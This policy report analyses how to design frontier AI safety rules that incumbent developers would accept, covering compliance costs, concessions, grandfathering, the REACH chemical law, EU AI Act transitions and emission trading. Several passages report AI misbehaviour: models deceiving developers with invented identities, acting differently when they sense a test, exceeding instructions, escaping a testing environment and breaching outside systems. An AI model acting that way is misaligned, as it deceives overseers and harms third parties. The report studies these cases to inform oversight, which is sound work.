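# Designing AI safety rules that incumbent developers have reasons to accept

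## What safety rules ask of AI developers and what acceptance means

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that require companies to test their frontier models, protect them from theft, report accidents and sometimes hold back a release. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and statutes usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The duties fall mostly on incumbent developers, the companies that already build and sell frontier models when lawmakers write the rules, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

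Compliance takes money and time, and these companies have the means to resist. Legislators met the same difficulty in energy, chemicals and finance, where they offered established firms exemptions, later deadlines, tradeable duties, legal protection or a guaranteed role. Such offers are concessions, meaning anything a rule gives companies to win their acceptance. A concession can bring an industry under a rule it would otherwise have blocked, or it can leave the rule with no effect. It is still unclear which designs could get AI developers to accept costly testing and alignment duties without making those duties ineffective.

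### The duties

Most existing laws start by requiring developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they find and limit the worst risks of their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach among American states and abroad. California's frameworks must cover how a large developer checks for catastrophic capabilities, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased models, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that developers must report on each new frontier model before deploying it.

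Testing for dangerous capabilities checks whether a model could help someone do great damage. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal law proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive hacking; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of human control. In each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests, why those tests are enough, which results trigger a safeguard and when it tells the government.

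A model is aligned when it pursues what its developers and users intend and stays inside the limits they set. Alignment is harder to demonstrate than capability. A model can show that it is able to break into a network by doing so, but good behaviour in a test proves little if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute ran into a version of this problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, such as inventing identities to deceive software developers, while often appearing to know that the setting was simulated. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets that it had stated were real. As part of its response, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra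 before wider use inside the company, according to its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a demanding form of outside audit, in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information evaluate a company's systems and practices against standards and verify its safety claims. A body that does this work is called an independent verifier. ARI divides the checks such a body could make into compliance assurance, which establishes whether a developer follows its own framework, and adequacy assurance, which establishes whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let accredited private verifiers help with compliance assurance once a competent market exists, but would never delegate the judgement of adequacy.

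Whether a developer must report a failure to officials depends on how the law defines an incident. During 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law did not require a report. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the state counts only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Lehane favours a broader duty to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems a developer's models have breached, even during development or testing.

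Security duties protect above all a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model.

The most intrusive duty is to wait. Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could order a developer to halt development, internal use or release. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) ties the risk of losing control of a model partly to whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The essay's legislative principles, as Mowshowitz (2026) labels them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include embedded evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit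 to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### What the duties cost

Published estimates of compliance costs mostly cover staff, paperwork and testing, and they apply poorly to frontier developers. For the EU's AI Act, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some AI systems into compliance and an overhead of up to 17% on development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, which predates ChatGPT. Both figures are for AI systems in general. American estimates apply no better, since AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* bases its figures on California's rules for privacy risk assessments.

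The two European figures also give very different amounts at frontier scale. ARI would cover only companies that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. €400,000 is less than half of one per cent of that sum, while 17% of it would be $17 million. Some of the paperwork can serve more than one government. For example, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May addresses both California's law and the EU's code of practice.

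Theory can predict the direction of the effect on profits, but not its size. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that licenses a language model to competing businesses. Accidents hurt those businesses, and the licensor captures only part of the value its safety work creates for them, so it may invest too little. A legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one also cuts profits, possibly enough to drive the licensor out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risk, which frontier rules mainly address.

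Delay is a different kind of burden, and the clearest case is OpenAI's in September 2026. The company was releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra out early that month and two sibling models within weeks, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that customers were to get it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

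The model's fault was closely related to its selling point. Gangwar reports that the new model was to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Jain said it had become more persistent in completing them, according to the Associated Press story that Japan Today published as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. An alignment test with real consequences will sometimes stop a product because of a trait that customers would have paid for.

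OpenAI gave up some weeks at the front of the market. Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models, an awkward announcement on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, and an opening for rivals with every incentive to ship, but gives no dollar figure. The loss was only partial. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions, so the money spent on training was not wasted, and in November it announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

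Those weeks can still cost far more than the tests. If a new model brought in an extra $10 million a day (an invented figure), a thirty-day delay would cost $300 million, several hundred times the €400,000 estimate. Customers who wait will spend some of that money later, but those who switch to a rival may not come back. Delays earlier in the process have costs too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

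Disclosure requires a company to give up some secrecy, which is harder to value than staff or time. Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be free to publish without the company editing their findings. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both sought significant control over publication in private talks. Its sources said the companies feared evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at one company while embedded at another. Some of the conflict may be unavoidable, because the facts a company most wants to keep secret can be the ones relevant to a model's risk.

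Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see. For measuring unfair treatment of two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals. For detecting a developer passing off a false answer as the model's own, access to the internals was decisive. For catching lies by language models, access to a single layer of internal activity gave most of the benefit. A regulator could therefore let a company keep more of its model secret in exchange for more queries and computing power, but only for certain audits. The first two tests used small classifiers, so it remains unknown how many more queries and how much more computing power would make up for reduced access to frontier models.

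### Why lawmakers want acceptance, and what they can offer

Acceptance means that a company supports a rule or decides not to fight it. Compliance is a separate step that comes later, if at all. A legislature can pass a rule over a company's objections, but the company can lobby to stop the bill or soften it line by line. If the bill passes, the company can sue, and a court may suspend the rule while the case runs.

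A company can also withhold information. ARI concedes that developers have the deepest technical expertise, so a regulator facing hostile companies would have to write standards for systems it barely knows. Jackson reports that when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Finally, a company can relocate or threaten to. Lehane warns against a framework that would drive innovation overseas. That threat is weaker where the rule applies to selling a model in a market, because a developer that relocates must still comply to sell there.

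It is now easy to find developers that accept safety rules in principle. Lehane lists duties OpenAI wants Congress to impose, including common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He says the company now backs some California bills it had declined to endorse, because models have since become much more capable. The dispute over publication rights suggests that much can remain unsettled after a company agrees in principle.

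The concessions available to lawmakers differ in what they give and in what they put at risk:

- Grandfathering exempts products, plants or firms that existed before a rule took effect.
- A phase-in starts a duty late or makes it stricter in steps.
- A tradeable obligation lets a company meet its duty by paying another company to do more than its share.
- Preemption replaces state laws on a matter with a national one.
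- A safe harbour protects a company from legal liability as long as it meets stated conditions.
- A guaranteed role gives established firms a fixed part in writing the standards or in running the system that checks them.
- Direct payment, through grants or tax relief, covers part of the cost.
- Universal coverage binds every rival to the same duty, so that no company loses ground by obeying.

A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Lawmakers can attach one to a rule to reassure the company or to a concession to protect the public. Under ARI's sunset clause, its whole plan would expire after nine years. The plan would also partially preempt state law. Compliance with the federal rule would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, but states could still demand more.

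### The acceptance condition

A company that cares only about cost will accept a rule when the rule's cost, minus the value of the concession, is no more than the cost it expects if talks fail. In symbols:

C − V ≤ p × L

C is the yearly cost of the rule, and V is the yearly value of the concession to the company. L is the cost of the laws that might come instead, and p is the chance that they come.

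In a hypothetical case, a proposed national rule would cost a developer $300 million a year. If the talks collapse, there is a 50% chance that states pass laws costing it $400 million a year. The expected cost of refusing is therefore $200 million a year, so the developer accepts only if it gets a concession worth at least $100 million a year. This minimum concession is the price of its acceptance, and it falls as the tougher state laws become more likely.

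| Chance of the state laws | Expected yearly cost of refusing | Smallest concession that wins acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $300 million |
| 25% | $100 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 60% | $240 million | $60 million |
| 75% | $300 million | none |
| 90% | $360 million | none |

Each ten-point rise in the probability that the state laws pass lowers the price by $40 million. At 75% the company accepts with no concession, and at 90% it would accept a national rule costing as much as $360 million. Costlier state laws also lower the price. If they cost $600 million, a 50% probability would bring the price to zero. Lawmakers can concede less if they make the threat of state laws credible, and a company gains from persuading them that those laws will never pass.

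The example assumes that a national deal ends the threat of state action. If states could still act, the developer would face the same expected $200 million cost whether it accepted or refused, and the concession would have to cover the full $300 million. This is much of why companies want preemption.

C should include only the costs that a rule adds. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra though no law required it to, so a law requiring that decision would have added nothing to its costs in that instance. Under the same law, a rival that would have released the model would have borne the full cost of the delay. The same rule therefore costs some developers more than others, and the most careful developers may need the smallest concessions to accept it. Lawmakers cannot observe C directly. If the developer in the example convinces them that the rule costs $400 million, the concession it appears to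 need doubles to $200 million.

### A test for gutting

A rule can meet the condition without protecting the public. A concession that makes a duty meaningless lowers a company's costs, so it can satisfy the inequality just as a cash grant can. Gutting a rule means weakening it until it no longer changes what companies do about the risk it was written for. Five questions help detect gutting.

1. Whom and what does the rule cover? ARI's thresholds are 10²⁶ computing operations for a model's training and $100 million in yearly training spend. Better algorithms may let models below the first line match those above it. Coverage can also fail through a definition, as California's definition of an incident did with the Hugging Face breach.

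2. How strict is the duty? ARI objects that current state laws require a framework without guaranteeing that it is adequate. The California and New York laws also treat help with weapons as a dangerous capability only when it reaches "expert-level assistance", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls a relatively high standard.

3. Can anyone outside the company check compliance? After the Hugging Face breach, Goyal and colleagues report, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

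4. Can the government enforce it? The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that high compliance costs combined with heavy penalties can push firms to obey the letter of a rule while dodging its purpose, so large fines do not settle the matter alone.

5. Can lawmakers or regulators tighten it later? Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise governments to keep the power to change a threshold's value and also to replace the measure behind it. ARI would have the regulator revise its standards on a fixed cycle and never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

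A single weakness can make a safety rule ineffective. A strict duty with large fines achieves nothing if it covers no model that anyone still sells, and an audit that excludes the relevant model cannot support enforcement. Other weaknesses do only temporary damage. If a phase-in delays a testing duty by a year, a year of protection is lost, but the rule can be fully effective afterwards if the start date holds and the later standard is strict. The same phase-in would defeat the rule if developers could keep renewing the delay, or if every dangerous model reached the market before the duty began.

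## The case for exempting existing models or allowing more time

A new law can reduce the value of things people built lawfully under the old one. Lawmakers often soften that loss with transition relief, which includes grandfathering, later deadlines and compensation. Masur and Nash (2010) observe in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* that companies often ask for such relief when the law changes.

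### Reasons to grant relief

The argument from reliance is that a developer chooses its data, training methods and release date under the rules in force at the time. If a legislature later demands records that nobody kept, or tests that had to be run during training, the developer may be unable to comply at a reasonable cost.

Shavell (2008), a Harvard law and economics paper, argues that past compliance with a rule can reduce the benefit of changing it. A company that has paid to meet the old standard would have to pay again to meet the new one, and the extra safety may not justify the second expense. Shavell therefore holds that lawmakers should sometimes exempt what already exists and apply the new standard only to what comes next.

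This argument fits some AI duties better than others. A rule limiting what data developers may train on could force them to retrain an old model from scratch. Incident reporting and protection against theft cost about the same for an old model as for a new one, so the cost of altering old models is no reason to exempt them from those duties.

Testing capacity is also limited. If every model must pass an outside evaluation by the same day, evaluators will have to rush or developers will have to wait. European legislators gave a similar reason when they postponed part of the EU's AI Act. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were both late, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

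Another argument for exemptions and delays is that they can win the votes of those who would lose from a new rule. Michael Trebilcock, a law professor at the University of Toronto, wrote *Dealing with Losers* (2014) about this problem. In an excerpt published by Policy Options, he argues that people often agree on what is wrong with a policy and roughly what should replace it, and that the hard part is getting from one to the other. One of his examples is Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. Parliament paid plantation owners £20 million, almost 40% of the national budget. The Act at first freed only children under six and made everyone else an "apprentice", to be released in 1838 or 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners were strong in the House of Lords.

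### Kaplow's objection

Louis Kaplow (1986) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*. He argued that uncertainty about future law resembles other uncertainty that markets already handle. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits the article with overturning the conventional wisdom of its time.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares relief from new rules to government compensation for flood damage. If the government pays for the damage, people build too much on flood plains because they profit in dry years without bearing the losses from floods. Similarly, the prospect of an uncompensated ban discourages a company from investing heavily in a possibly dangerous product, which is desirable if the product turns out to be harmful. The prospect of relief removes that caution. Kaplow also finds the reliance argument circular, since companies can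 reasonably expect relief only where governments usually grant it. Frontier developers also have a weak claim to surprise, because the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and a company that starts training a model now knows that regulation is coming.

An invented example shows how Kaplow and Shavell can both be right. A safeguard prevents $30 million of harm. It costs $10 million if a developer builds it in during training and $40 million if the developer adds it later, and there is a 50% chance that a law will require it. Without relief, skipping the safeguard has an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer spends the $10 million during training. If it expects an exemption for existing models, it skips the safeguard. Forcing the change would then cost $40 million to prevent $30 million of harm, so an exemption looks sensible, even though the developer skipped the $10 million safeguard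 only because it expected that exemption. Kaplow warns that if a government promises no relief and then grants it, soon nobody will believe the promise.

This analysis mostly assumes that the reform is good and will pass anyway. Trebilcock worries that it may not pass, and believes that major reforms are feasible when leaders combine relief for the losers with an appeal to the public's values as well as its interests. Kaplow replies that relief can reduce opposition to bad reforms as easily as to good ones, and that in practice it may go only to losers with influence. Kaplow adds that relief makes lobbying for favourable laws more attractive, because the beneficiaries can expect compensation when the favour ends.

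The disagreement is mainly about how much relief improves a rule's chance of passing. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 100 units of harm and has a 40% chance of passing, while a version with relief would prevent 80 units and has a 70% chance. The strict rule has an expected benefit of 40 units and the softer one 56. But if companies expect relief and become careless beforehand, causing more than 16 units of harm, the strict rule is better. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. The 1833 case shows that committed reformers thought relief necessary, but not how long abolition would have taken without it.

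Kaplow is more useful on which kind of relief to choose. For a given amount of relief, compensation does the least damage, because the harmful activity stops at once. Grandfathering is worse, because existing producers continue the activity. A general delay is usually worse still, because it also exempts new products, and companies may hurry to launch them before the deadline. If lawmakers must soften a rule, Kaplow often prefers a weaker duty now to a full duty later, because the last tenth of a rule's strictness usually adds much less than a tenth of its benefit. For AI, that would favour requiring tests for the most dangerous capabilities at once and adding the others later.

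### How REACH staged its deadlines

The EU's chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), is the best case for phasing in requirements. According to the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), a company may sell a chemical in the EU only if it has registered the substance and supplied the required safety data. Thousands of unregistered substances were already on the market, so legislators set three deadlines based on how much of a substance a company made or imported each year.

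| Deadline | Yearly volume | Registrations | Existing substances newly registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | over 1,000 tonnes | 20,175 | 3,483 |
| 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 9,030 | 2,998 |
| 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes | 32,515 | 7,462 |

The figures for the first deadline come from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA 2011), those for the second from ECHA releases, and those for the third from ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). Some especially hazardous chemicals had to meet the 2010 deadline even at lower volumes.

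Only existing substances got extra time. Companies had to register new ones immediately, so they could not gain by rushing a product to market. This avoided what Kaplow sees as the worst feature of a general delay. The agency also granted little hardship relief. Before the 2018 deadline, it accepted 576 of companies' 672 requests for special treatment, compared with more than 33,000 files submitted.

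By the final REACH deadline, companies had registered about 21,550 substances, well below the 30,000 that the European Chemicals Agency had projected, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). The number of files, however, came close to the forecast. According to the compliance firm 3E, the agency's possible explanations include changes in European production and companies' decisions about cost.

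Companies submitted many files, but the quality was poor. Before issuing a registration number, the agency checked whether a file was complete but not whether its science was adequate. The German environment agency and BfR later examined 1,814 files on chemicals in the highest volume band. Umweltbundesamt's *Chemicals Regulation REACH* reports that 58% failed at least one of seven requirements and 27% failed two or more. The study itself, BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, found only one file that met every requirement screened. The other 42% had no clear failure but left at least one point unresolved, often because the company had cited data on a similar chemical or argued that it did not need a test. Such arguments can be legitimate, since they spare animals from testing.

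Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) found somewhat better results in the next band, 100 to 1,000 tonnes, where it rated an average of 45% of entries compliant, 24% non-compliant and 31% unresolved. BfR puts the compliant share in the top band at about a third, and cautions that the results do not mean every file was incomplete.

The chemicals agency's own checks have found higher failure rates. The Rose Sheet's *ECHA* reports that 69% of the 2010 files the agency checked fell short. Important information was missing in 168 of 184 cases in 2016, according to Food Packaging Forum, and a Food Packaging Forum report two years later says the agency asked for more information in 211 of 286 cases in 2018. In 2025, 214 checks led to 208 requests for data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). The agency often picks files that look suspicious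 or chemicals that cause concern, so these figures overstate the failure rate across all files, and the German studies are a better guide to it.

REACH originally required the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to check only 5% of files. In June 2019, nine years after the first deadline, ECHA (2019) announced a plan to raise the minimum to 20%. The agency can revoke a registration if a company ignores its requests, but until then the company can usually keep selling its chemical.

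Staging therefore brought the industry under the rule, and the prospect of automatically losing the market gave companies a strong reason to file, but much less reason to file good data. Under an AI law with the same design, a regulator could collect a safety report for every frontier model and still learn little. A developer might argue that a new model closely resembles one it has already tested, much as chemical companies cited data on similar substances, and a regulator that checks only for completeness would accept the argument. The regulator would need to judge the tests before letting a model stay on sale.

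Britain's post-Brexit version of REACH, the EU's chemicals law, shows that letting companies register before they supply data can limit what a regulator is able to check. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) let companies carry over their EU registrations and supply the evidence later. At the end of 2025 most files still contained little data, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, so inspectors concentrated on new substances and completed 13 checks that year.

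The registration figures measure compliance, however. They don't establish that staging won the chemical industry's acceptance when legislators were writing the law.

### What the EU's AI Act gives existing products

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and biometric identification. Frontier developers are mainly concerned with the rules for models, which have applied since 2 August 2025 and require extra evaluation, incident reporting and security for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

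Models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission would fully enforce the duties, with fines, only from August 2026, and would be lenient before then towards companies that had signed its code of practice. The two-year grace period covers only existing models and ends on a fixed date, as the grace periods under REACH did.

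High-risk systems are treated more generously. A system on sale before the rules start is exempt for as long as its design does not change significantly, with no end date if it is meant for private customers. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* makes an exception for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

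In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the AI rules for high-risk systems. The deadline for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a floating date that depended on when standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A floating date protects companies from having to comply before they have standards to follow, but it also lets anyone who can slow the standards delay the law. Fixed dates avoid that problem, though legislators have already postponed them once.

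The postponement also enlarged the exemption. The exemption covers whatever is on sale when the rules start, so new hiring and education systems had sixteen more months to qualify. The Omnibus settled that a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards with no new obligations. A company that expects to sell hiring software in 2028 therefore has good reason to launch a version in November 2027. The Omnibus thus combines a general delay with grandfathering, a pairing that Kaplow singles out as an especially large escape.

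Legislators were stricter elsewhere in the package. Providers of existing systems that generate synthetic content got only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as artificial. The Act's bans, including a new one on AI-made sexual images of people who have not consented, apply to both old and new systems. So the EU has granted relief mainly from rules that require providers to build a testing and paperwork process, not from bans on plainly harmful practices.

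### What exactly to exempt

How long an exemption lasts depends on what it covers. A power plant can run for decades, but developers soon replace a hosted AI model with a better one. OpenAI announced a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months of releasing it. An exemption for only the specific model on sale on a given date would lose most of its commercial value within months. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because people keep using copies after the developer releases a replacement.

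An exemption for a company would have no such limit, since it would cover all of the company's future models. The company would also gain an advantage over new rivals that had to comply. Kaplow points out that this kind of grandfathering can leave existing producers better off than if the law had never changed.

Exempting a model family would be too loose, because the developer decides which products share a name. If a law exempted "GPT-6", OpenAI could keep releasing stronger systems as GPT-6.3 and GPT-6.4. Exempting a training method would also be too loose, because developers can apply the same method with more data and computing power. The exemption would then cover models far more capable than any that lawmakers had in mind.

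Even an exemption for a single model fails if the law loosely defines when a model becomes a new one. Developers build most products by training a large base model on huge amounts of data, then training it further to follow instructions, write code or act as an agent. This further training can change the model's behaviour a great deal. OpenAI, for instance, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but still planned to build later versions on its base model.

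The Commission's approach leaves a gap here. The Commission, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and that everything the developer does afterwards belongs to the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the result of the original provider's later work as "never a new model". But another company that modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original becomes the provider of a new one.

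A hypothetical base model is trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and goes on sale in June 2025. In 2026, its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations to turn it into an agent that can break into computer networks. An outside company that did the same work would be well over the limit of 1 × 10²⁵ operations and would take on duties for its modification. For the original developer, the agent would still count as the same model. If the Commission applied that reading to the grace period, the agent would keep the base model's June 2025 date, and its developer could wait until August 2027 to comply.

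The lifecycle approach is sensibly meant to make a developer's duties follow a model through its updates. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. The gap closes by itself in August 2027, but in a law that permanently exempted existing models, the same definition would let a developer keep building on one exempt base model for years.

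Applying the one-third test to the original developer would help only a little. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The threshold also rises with the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it would be 10²⁶, the amount at which ARI's proposal would treat an entire model as frontier. And if regulators counted each round of training separately, a developer could double the original computing power in five rounds of 20% each without reaching the threshold.

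A better definition would exempt only the exact weights on sale on the cut-off date, together with the tools and safeguards that came with them. It would treat the model as new when anyone, including the original developer, does one of the following:

- trains it further, once all the training since the cut-off adds up to more than a fixed number of operations;
- makes it measurably better at a dangerous capability, or measurably more likely to deceive or exceed its instructions;
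- gives it tools or permissions that let it do things the exempt version could not;
- removes or weakens a safeguard.

The limit on training is easy to audit, but the Commission acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. The test of capability and behaviour catches cases where a little training has a large effect. That test needs a baseline, so a developer should have to hand over the old model's test results to qualify for the exemption. The condition on tools matters because a model can become more dangerous without further training, for example when a developer connects it to a company's servers.

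Developers update models often, and requiring a full evaluation after each update would discourage them from fixing faults. For narrow repairs, such as closing a security hole, a regulator could require a short test comparing the model before and after the repair, and a full evaluation only if that test showed a significant change.

A tight exemption is also worth less to the developer. In the earlier example of the acceptance condition, a rule cost $300 million a year and the developer wanted a concession worth $100 million a year. If its current model will sell for another six months, exempting that model saves at most $150 million in total. Spread over the nine years that ARI's plan would run, that is about $17 million a year, and the developer would accept the rule only if the chance of tougher state laws rose from 50% to about 71%. To provide the full $100 million a year through delay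 alone, lawmakers would have to postpone the rule for three of the nine years, and several generations of models would reach the market untested in that time.

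## The case for duties that companies can trade

Tradeable obligations can reward companies without postponing protection, unlike exemptions and delays. In the best-known kind, cap and trade, a government limits the total amount of a harmful activity, divides that total into permits, and lets companies buy and sell them. Permits are worth money, so lawmakers can give them away to win support without raising the limit.

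### How trading works

Suppose two power plants each emit 30 tons of a pollutant, and a new law requires each to cut 10 tons. The first plant can cut up to 20 tons at $200 a ton, while the second pays $600 a ton. If each makes its own cuts, the first spends $2,000 and the second $6,000, for a total of $8,000. If the first plant makes all 20 tons of cuts, the same reduction costs $4,000.

Trading can produce the cheaper result even if the regulator doesn't know either plant's costs. The regulator issues 40 permits of one ton each and gives 20 to each plant. Any permit price between $200 and $600 benefits both. At $400, the second plant buys ten permits for $4,000 and avoids spending $6,000 on cuts. The first plant spends $4,000 to cut 20 tons and recovers all of it by selling its ten spare permits. Without trading, it would have spent $2,000 on cuts.

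At that price the 40 permits are worth $16,000. The public gets that money if the government auctions the permits, and the plants' owners keep it if the government gives them away. Emissions are 40 tons either way, because the number of permits sets the total. Free permits therefore transfer wealth to incumbents without loosening the cap. Exempting the second plant would also have pleased its owner, but it would have added 10 tons of pollution.

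### The Acid Rain Program

The United States first tried tradable duties on a large scale with sulphur dioxide, which coal-fired power plants emit and turns into acid in the air. Throughout the 1980s, bills to clean up old plants failed. *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee) attributes this to a few powerful opponents. John Dingell, who chaired the main House committee, blocked every clean air bill, mostly because he feared stricter rules for cars. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, blocked the bills in the Senate, and President Reagan opposed environmental regulation generally.

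The 1988 elections weakened this opposition. George H. W. Bush had campaigned on the environment, and George Mitchell, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. Bush's administration adopted a trading plan influenced by one from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Schmalensee helped prepare the administration's proposal and Joskow advised on the later regulations, so they know the process well but are not independent of it.

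The 1990 law was meant to cut yearly emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, in two phases. From 1995 to 1999 it covered the 261 dirtiest generating units, which together had to cut about 3.5 million tons a year. From 2000 it covered nearly all fossil-fuel power plants under a national cap of 8.95 million tons, about half the 1980 level. Each permit allowed one ton, and companies could save unused permits for later years. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously, and a company without enough permits paid $2,000 for each excess ton.

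Congress gave almost all the permits away. In the first phase, the basic formula multiplied a plant's average fuel use in 1985–87 by a standard emission rate of 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (a measure of heat). In the second phase, which began in 2000, the rate was 1.2 pounds or the plant's actual 1985 rate, whichever was lower. For example, a plant that burned fuel containing 40 trillion units of heat a year and emitted 4 pounds per million, or 80,000 tons a year, would have received about 50,000 permits a year in the first phase and about 24,000 in the second. A dirtier plant with the same fuel use would have received no more, and nobody could raise their share by burning extra coal in 1990.

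Legislators fought over the permits, which they expected to be worth about $5 billion a year. About 30 provisions governed the second phase, and some helped only one state or company. The North Dakota senator who chaired the relevant committee secured extra permits for the state's lignite plants. In the first phase, Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared a bonus of 200,000 permits a year. Companies that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, received another 3.5 million permits in total. Scrubbers let a plant keep burning high-sulphur coal, so this bonus protected miners in the states that produced that coal.

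A provision called the ratchet kept these favours from destroying the cap. It covered nearly all the promised permits, and if they added up to more than a fixed total, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to shrink them in proportion. In 1992 the EPA cut them by about 9.6%, when most participants had expected less than 5%. But some bonuses lay outside the ratchet, and until 2009 the EPA could issue about 9.4 million permits a year, roughly 5% above the permanent cap. The scrubber bonus came from starting the first phase a year early, so companies in effect got back that year's extra cuts.

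Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, judge that utilities would have strongly opposed an auction and that giving permits away free let Congress build the most political support. The wider clean air law passed 89 to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House, but it also covered smog and toxic pollutants, and neither chamber voted on the permits separately.

Joskow and Schmalensee therefore simulated the missing votes, assuming that members preferred whichever formula gave their state more permits. Equal percentage cuts for every state would have lost to a formula based on a standard emission rate, by 70 to 24 in the Senate and 303 to 126 in the House. The formula Congress used beat or tied the three alternatives they tested, assuming that members ignored differences of less than 5%.

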